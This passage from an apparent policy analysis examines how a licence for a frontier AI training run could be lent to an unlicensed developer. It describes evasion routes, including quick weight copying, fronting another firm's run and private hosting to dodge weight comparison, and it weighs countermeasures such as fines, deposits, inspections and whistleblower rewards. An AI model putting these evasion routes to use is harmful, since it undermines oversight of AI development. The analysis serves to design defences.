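Cedar would have to block transfers in advance because copying is quick. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. An ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second could send that in about 27 minutes. Cedar's traffic records would show the transfer, but perhaps only after it had finished.

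The authority could also delay the release for a few days while it repeated some segments. After release, control is much harder because, as Shavit warns, people can copy weights undetectably and run the model on consumer chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention "model locking", which would use hardware to restrict where a model can run. The permit could instead require Alder to keep the weights in monitored storage and serve its customers from there. Alder would reasonably object that this tied it to one cloud company for the life of the model.

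### When Alder declares Birch's run as its own

Suppose Birch sends Alder its code and data in January. Alder puts its own name on them, makes the commitment and applies for the permit. On 1 March, the chips attest that they are running the declared code. Cedar's measurements show training on the expected scale. The checkpoints pass every test because the declared code and data did produce them. Cedar then releases the weights to Alder's storage, as the permit requires.

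None of these checks tests whether the project is really Alder's. But Birch gains nothing from borrowing the licence until it can use the model, and that use may leave evidence.

Alder might send Birch the weights. If Alder rents its storage from a cloud company, the permit could require that company to record and report large transfers. Alder could avoid this by copying the weights onto a disk in its own office. It could also keep the weights and let Birch use the model over the internet, but Alder's servers would then have to handle Birch's traffic for as long as the arrangement lasted.

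Birch would also need machines to run the model for its customers. Heim and colleagues suggest that the operators of such machines could check whether a frontier model has a licence before hosting it. Birch's operator could ask for the permit under which Birch trained the model, and Birch wouldn't have one. Comparing hashes would be too weak a check because changing a single weight changes the hash. An investigator with access to Birch's model could instead compare its weights with Alder's checkpoints. A lightly altered copy would have weights close to the original's, unlike a model trained separately. Birch could escape this check by running the model privately on its own chips.

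Alder's behaviour might also look odd. A company that has spent $820 million on a model would normally sell it, build products with it or train it further, so the authority could ask six months later what Alder had done with the model. Alder's best way to avoid suspicion would be to use the model itself as well, which would make the loan look like an ordinary project.

The commitment could then become useful if a former Birch employee came forward with a copy of Birch's code from January. The authority could make Alder open its commitment and compare the committed code with the copy. A match wouldn't prove who wrote the code, but Alder would have to explain the match and could no longer substitute a different version of its code.

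### Changes during the run and secret designs

Legitimate training runs rarely go exactly to plan. Engineers adjust the settings, remove bad data, fix bugs, go back to an earlier checkpoint and replace broken chips. Alder might be unable to finish if the permit banned every change, but if the permit put no limit on changes, Alder could introduce Birch's project as an amendment.

A workable rule might let Alder make routine changes immediately, as long as it sent the authority a new commitment the same day. Alder would need approval before changing the model's design, most of its data, the computation limit, the cluster or the destination of the weights. The authority would have to decide quickly, as it would on new affiliates.

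Committing to training data is harder in reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, which don't exist when the run starts. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the method to this kind of training, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't cover it. Alder could commit to the tasks and the scoring program, but the authority would still have to check the attempts as the model made them.

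Developers would also object to disclosing their code, data and weights, which are among their most valuable secrets. A commitment keeps the code secret, but a checker who repeats part of the training needs all three. Choi and colleagues assume that the developer trusts the checker with them.

Shavit's answer is a *trusted cluster*, a group of chips that both sides have examined and that is disconnected from outside networks. Alder would load its files there, the cluster would check them against the hashes and repeat the chosen segments, and the authority would learn only the result. The cluster would need hardware similar enough to Cedar's to reproduce the training, so the authority would have to keep buying new chips. The cluster would also hold material from every licensed developer, making it an obvious target for spies. Alder might accept it more readily if the authority built it inside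 Cedar's data centre and erased the files after each check.

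## Inspection, penalties and the price of lending a licence

A developer that is willing to lend its licence can pass nearly every check on its keys, its officers and the training run. The authority can still try to make lending unprofitable. If Alder weighs Birch's fee against the risk, lending pays when

*fee > chance of detection × (fine + value of the lost licence)*

In an invented example, Alder is an established developer whose licence is worth $1 billion to it, the fine for lending the licence is $100 million, and the authority detects one loan in ten. Alder's expected loss is 10% × $1.1 billion = $110 million, so it gains by lending the licence for any fee above that. The $1 billion is the profit Alder expects from future runs. Because the licence covers only one run, Alder would lose that profit only if it were also banned from applying again. The ban would have to cover Alder's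 owners and officers too, who could otherwise apply through a new company.

| Holder | Value of future licences | Money the authority can collect | Expected loss at 10% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | $1 billion | $100 million | $110 million |
| Developer that has fallen behind | $100 million | $100 million | $20 million |
| Shell company | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Shell company with a deposit | Nothing | $200 million | $20 million |

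A developer in financial trouble is much more likely to lend its licence than a successful one, so the authority should monitor holders' finances after it issues their licences. For the established developer, doubling the fine would add only $10 million to the expected loss, while doubling the chance of detection would add $110 million.

Birch also has a limit on what it would pay. Suppose its model would be worth $400 million more than the $820 million run costs, and that the authority would seize the model and fine Birch $100 million if it detected the loan. With a 10% chance of detection, Birch expects to gain 90% × $400 million − 10% × $920 million = $268 million before paying Alder, so any fee between $110 million and $268 million would suit both companies. Once the chance of detection reaches about 17%, no fee would suit both. But if Birch has already copied the weights to somewhere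 the authority can't reach, it risks only the fine, and the chance of detection would have to reach about 33% to rule out a deal.

Real lenders may not calculate like this. Two of the Americans who lent their identities to remote workers got about $4,000 each and ended up with criminal convictions. Alder's directors would have better lawyers, but they would also have to guess the chance of detection.

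### Giving a shell something to lose

The authority would need a deposit of $1.1 billion, more than the run costs, to give a shell the same expected loss as the established developer. An honest newcomer that borrowed this at 8% for six months would pay $44 million in interest. Closer inspection could partly replace a large deposit. If the authority watched new companies closely enough to detect half of all licence loans, a deposit of $220 million would have the same effect, and the interest would be $8.8 million.

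Birch might supply the deposit itself, but then Birch would lose the money. A minimum-assets rule for Alder is easier to get round, because Birch could lend Alder the money and take it back once the authority had read the accounts. A bank guarantee would tie up less of an honest developer's cash than a deposit. The bank would have to pay the authority and then recover the money from Alder, so it would have a reason to find out who was behind the company.

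Birch can't serve a prison sentence for an officer, though an officer could demand more money for taking the risk. Mondaq's *DOJ Announces Significant Enforcement Actions Targeting Customs And Trade Fraud* describes an importer, MGI International, whose chief operating officer pleaded guilty to a smuggling conspiracy involving almost $500,000 in unpaid duties. Prosecutors agreed to seek up to 24 months in prison and did not charge the company, which had reported itself. A shell company's officers may be nominees who know very little, so a licensing law should also make whoever instructs them liable.

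Joint liability would let the authority collect the whole penalty from either Alder or Birch. It helps most when a rich borrower uses a poor lender's licence. American customs settlements have similarly included related parties. According to Mondaq's *Two Settlements, One Message* (2026), two Canadian steel companies and their part-owner agreed to pay $19 million between them in May 2026. In another case, two Perfectus aluminium companies and four affiliated warehousing companies agreed to pay $549.5 million, less than a fifth of the duties they had allegedly avoided.

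If Alder and Birch are both liable, each has a reason to keep quiet. The authority could offer a lower penalty to whichever confesses first. Alder might then plan to take the fee, let the run finish and confess. To prevent this, the offer should apply only if Alder gives up the fee and confesses before the weights leave Cedar.

### How often inspectors look

American export controls give some idea of how much inspection a government manages. An end-use check is a visit to confirm that a buyer is genuine or that goods are where the exporter said they would be. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment.

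Export control officers at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. Axios (2025) reports that there were 12 of these officers in June 2025, which works out at about 135 checks each a year. Lawfare reported that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, where several of the alleged smuggling routes ran. The number of officers had risen to 25 by July 2026, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, asked Congress for 65 (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He said his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

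None of this shows how likely a violation is to be detected, because nobody knows how many violations there were. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect. The State Department separately checks arms exports, and less than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Officials probably choose many of those cases because something looks wrong, so the unfavourable rate among all arms exports should be lower.

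A training authority would have far fewer places to visit. With a dozen licensed runs a year, it could inspect each one six times in 72 visits. If each visit had an independent 10% chance of exposing a loan, six visits would have a 47% chance of exposing it. But the visits wouldn't be independent, since a story that satisfied one inspector would probably satisfy the next. The authority should therefore vary what it examines, for example by checking payments one week and interviewing engineers another.

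### What companies have paid

The biggest recent penalties have gone to established companies. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, resolved civil and criminal cases over sales to an alias of a Chinese military university. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) puts the combined penalties and forfeitures at $140 million.

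In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories, agreed to pay $252 million for sending equipment worth about $126 million to a restricted Chinese chipmaker through South Korea. The penalty was the second largest BIS had ever imposed and the most the law allowed.

The usual penalty is much smaller. BIS completed 53 administrative cases in fiscal 2025 and imposed $108 million in civil penalties. Cadence's share was $95 million, so the other 52 cases averaged about $250,000. Companies that report themselves pay less. *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (Morales, 2026) describes a penalty of half the value of the goods. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports that Exyte, a German engineering company, paid $1.5 million when the maximum was over $5 million.

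The maximum civil fine for a US export control violation is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. David Peters, who runs BIS's enforcement arm, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) that this was too little to deter violators. He was asking for more powers, but a simple calculation supports his claim. If a licensing law capped the fine at twice Alder's fee and the chance of detection were 10%, the expected fine would be at most a fifth of the fee. The fine alone would not deter Alder unless the authority caught at least half of all loans. If the cap were instead twice the price of the computation, the maximum fine for Alder's run would be $1.64 billion, and the expected fine at the same 10% chance of detection would be up to $164 million.

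The threat of losing the licence may also be weaker than it looks. According to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*, BIS barred Applied Materials from exporting for three years but suspended the ban as long as the company paid and completed its audits. Evertiq's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* (2026) adds that the employees responsible, including senior executives, have left and that the Justice Department closed its investigation without action. Governments are reluctant to shut down an important company. If Alder expects the same treatment, it can leave out the $1 billion when it calculates its expected loss, which then falls from $110 million to $10 million. The law could make the ban automatic once a court has found that a company lent its licence, though this would also hurt Alder's innocent customers and staff.

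Prison statistics are hard to apply to licence lending. In fiscal 2025, BIS's investigations led to 65 convictions of people and companies and 2,668 months of prison, about 41 months per conviction. But the total includes people who smuggled drugs and guns, and the Chinese national sentenced in California for conspiring to export AI chips got a year and a day.

Penalties also arrive late. Applied Materials made its last illegal shipment in July 2022, three and a half years before the settlement. BIS opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024, and prosecutors had announced no charges by mid-November 2026. If Alder values money 10% less for each year it is delayed, a four-year delay cuts its expected loss from $110 million to roughly $72 million. Mondaq reports that Peters supports giving the government ten years to bring export cases, up from five, which would catch more violators but no sooner.

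A deadline for investigations would help more. Tulsa Today's *CBP Uncovers Record $1 Billion* (2026), a statement from the American customs agency, says the law requires certain investigations of duty evasion to finish within a year. A 90-day training run could end long before such a deadline, so the authority would need the power to pause training within days on reasonable suspicion and argue about fines later.

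### Paying people to talk

Someone who knows that a licence has been lent might report it for money. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says that informants would get 10–30% of the fines collected and protection from retaliation, and that BIS would have to start investigating any credible report within 60 days.

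On the same terms, a $100 million fine for lending would earn an informant between $10 million and $30 million. If 20 people knew about the loan, any of them could be the first to claim the reward, and matching even the smallest reward for each of them to keep them quiet would cost Alder and Birch $200 million. That is more than Alder's expected loss in the original example. But a holder that is a shell company with no money could not pay the fine that funds the reward, so the authority should pay the reward from the deposit or from a public fund.

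*Whistleblowers Welcomed* (Quinn, 2026) credits an older whistleblower reward programme, run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, with over $6.3 billion in penalties and over $2.2 billion in awards. Quinn's law firm represents whistleblowers, and the totals don't show how much of the wrongdoing the authorities would have found anyway.

Informants can wait years for an award. Mondaq's *DOJ's Year‑End Customs Fraud Enforcement Signals What's Ahead In 2026* describes a $9.75 million award in December 2025 on a claim from 2022. According to Mondaq's *IRS Whistleblower Program Reform*, people who report tax fraud wait 11 years on average, and many lose the motivation to report again.

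In October 2026, the Justice Department tried a faster way to reward tips about fraud in healthcare and federal benefits. It may pay $10,000 to $30,000 once prosecutors file charges, without waiting for a fine, according to The Legal 500's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Program Paying Up To $30,000 For Tips* (2026). A training authority could pay a first instalment when a report leads it to stop a training run. It would also have to start acting on a report sooner than the Senate bill requires, since Birch could finish two-thirds of its training in 60 days. A rival might make a false report to interrupt Alder's work, so the authority should look for some supporting evidence before it orders a pause.

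### What the operator gains by asking

The law also has to decide when Cedar is liable for a customer that deceives it. Under strict liability, Cedar would pay however careful it had been. Suppose the fine is $100 million and Cedar makes a 10% profit on rentals. A small customer that rents 758 H100s for 90 days pays $3.3 million and earns Cedar $330,000. Cedar would lose money on average if the chance of this customer bringing a fine exceeded 0.33%, for example because its booking might secretly be part of a larger run. Alder's booking earns Cedar $82 million, so Cedar would accept it unless the chance of a fine was above 82%. A flat fine would therefore lead Cedar to turn away university laboratories and start-ups, while hardly affecting the bookings the law is meant to control.

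With a fine of twice the rental price, Cedar would apply the same limit to both customers, turning away either one if the risk was above 5%. The fine would still punish an operator that checked thoroughly but was fooled by a front company.

Making Cedar liable only for what it knows avoids that unfairness, but rewards it for not asking who will receive the weights. The answer might cost it $82 million in profit, while not asking lets it keep the profit and truthfully say it didn't know.

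The law could remove the advantage of not asking by presuming knowledge from silence, as BIS's rule on remote access does. It would list the questions Cedar must ask, and treat Cedar as knowing about the loan if it had no answers on file. Cedar would be safe if it had asked, checked the answers against its own records and followed up anything that didn't fit. The size of the fine still matters. At a 10% chance of detection, a $100 million fine would cost Cedar $10 million on average, far less than its $82 million profit, while a fine of twice the rental price would cost it $164 million.

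Chip manufacturing offers some evidence that companies can work with a presumption. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* cites a letter in which Representative Moolenaar says foundries have generally complied with the rule that presumes their advanced chips are restricted. He also complains that a May 2025 government announcement left it unclear whether the rule still fully applied.

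The Cadence case shows why operators need a follow-up duty. BIS alleged that the company had "reason to know" who its customer really was. Miller & Chevalier reports that Cadence's lawyers had spotted the connection and worked to drop the customer, but the company then exported to an associated entity. An operator should be liable based on what any of its departments knows, or its sales staff could keep dealing with a customer that its lawyers had rejected.

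Criminal charges should require more than a missing form. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) explains that BIS brings civil cases over exports, while prosecutors handle cases with evidence of wilful or knowing misconduct. It also advises operators to log who uses their machines, when and from where, and to write audit and suspension rights into their contracts. Cedar would need those rights to follow up a doubtful answer.

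### Telling other operators about a refusal

Suppose five operators have clusters big enough for Alder's run, and each has an independent 60% chance of recognising that Alder is a front and refusing it. The chance that all five refuse is only about 8%, so Alder would find a cluster about 92% of the time.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that a supplier may make such a decision without any government listing, so other sellers might not hear of it. RedState, a partisan conservative outlet, cites China expert Chris McGuire in *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) as saying that Megaspeed kept buying chips after that. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

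Competition law is a serious obstacle to operators telling each other which customers they have refused. A handful of companies that agree on whom to reject could shut a newcomer out of the market, and some cloud companies also develop AI models and would benefit if a rival could not get chips. It would be safer for each operator to report refusals to the authority. If Alder then approached another operator, that operator would see only an instruction in the register to contact the authority before connecting any chips. CNAS (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, suggests a similar arrangement for chip smuggling, in which government agencies would share leads with the companies concerned.

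A central file also limits the loss of privacy. The next operator wouldn't see Alder's bank statements or the names of its investors, and the authority could delete a report it investigated and found baseless.

Most refusals might well be mistakes. If two of every 100 applicants are fronts, an operator that refuses 80% of fronts and 5% of honest companies will refuse 1.6 fronts and 4.9 honest companies on average. About three-quarters of the companies it refuses are honest. The authority should therefore investigate each refusal and never impose an automatic ban.

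Alder should hear about the report within a day or so, and get a decision within perhaps ten days from officials who had no part in the original refusal. It could then appeal to a court. An operator that reported a competitor in bad faith should pay for the delay. But a detailed explanation would show Birch how to build a better front. So, as with the original application, the authority could name the facts in doubt but not its sources, and let a judge see the full file.

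### Governments that protect a lender

Fines and prison sentences depend on a government willing and able to impose them. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, raises the question of whether BIS can effectively penalise companies with no American presence, such as the small resellers in Singapore and Malaysia that often appear in smuggling cases. The *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says smugglers often use shell companies in places with limited enforcement capacity.

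A country that lacks inspectors needs money, training and joint visits. BIS checked Megaspeed on a joint visit with Singaporean officers. Cooperation can also fall short on the American side. RedState reports that Singapore held the passport of Megaspeed's former chief executive for eight months while it sought American help to trace servers. Two people familiar with the case told RedState that the US government's cooperation was limited.

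A government might also protect Alder deliberately, perhaps because it wants Birch's model. The threat of a fine or prison terms for its officers would then no longer deter Alder. It could lose only what it has at risk abroad, so the authority should hold deposits in another country. Foreign operators could also stop accepting licences from a government that repeatedly kept inspectors out. This would hurt honest developers in that country, and governments might threaten to do it to gain leverage in unrelated disputes, as the United States and China have done with export controls.

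A fairer rule would let honest developers from such a country apply for a licence in the country where the data centre is. If Cedar's government examined Alder and held its deposit, Alder's home government could no longer protect Alder from losing the money or its access to the machines. Alder's payroll, bank records and engineers would still be in its home country, but Cedar's government could refuse the licence if it wasn't allowed to examine them. This would not work if Cedar and Alder were in the same country. Other governments could then withhold new chips and spare parts from Cedar, but this would put little pressure on a country that made its own chips.
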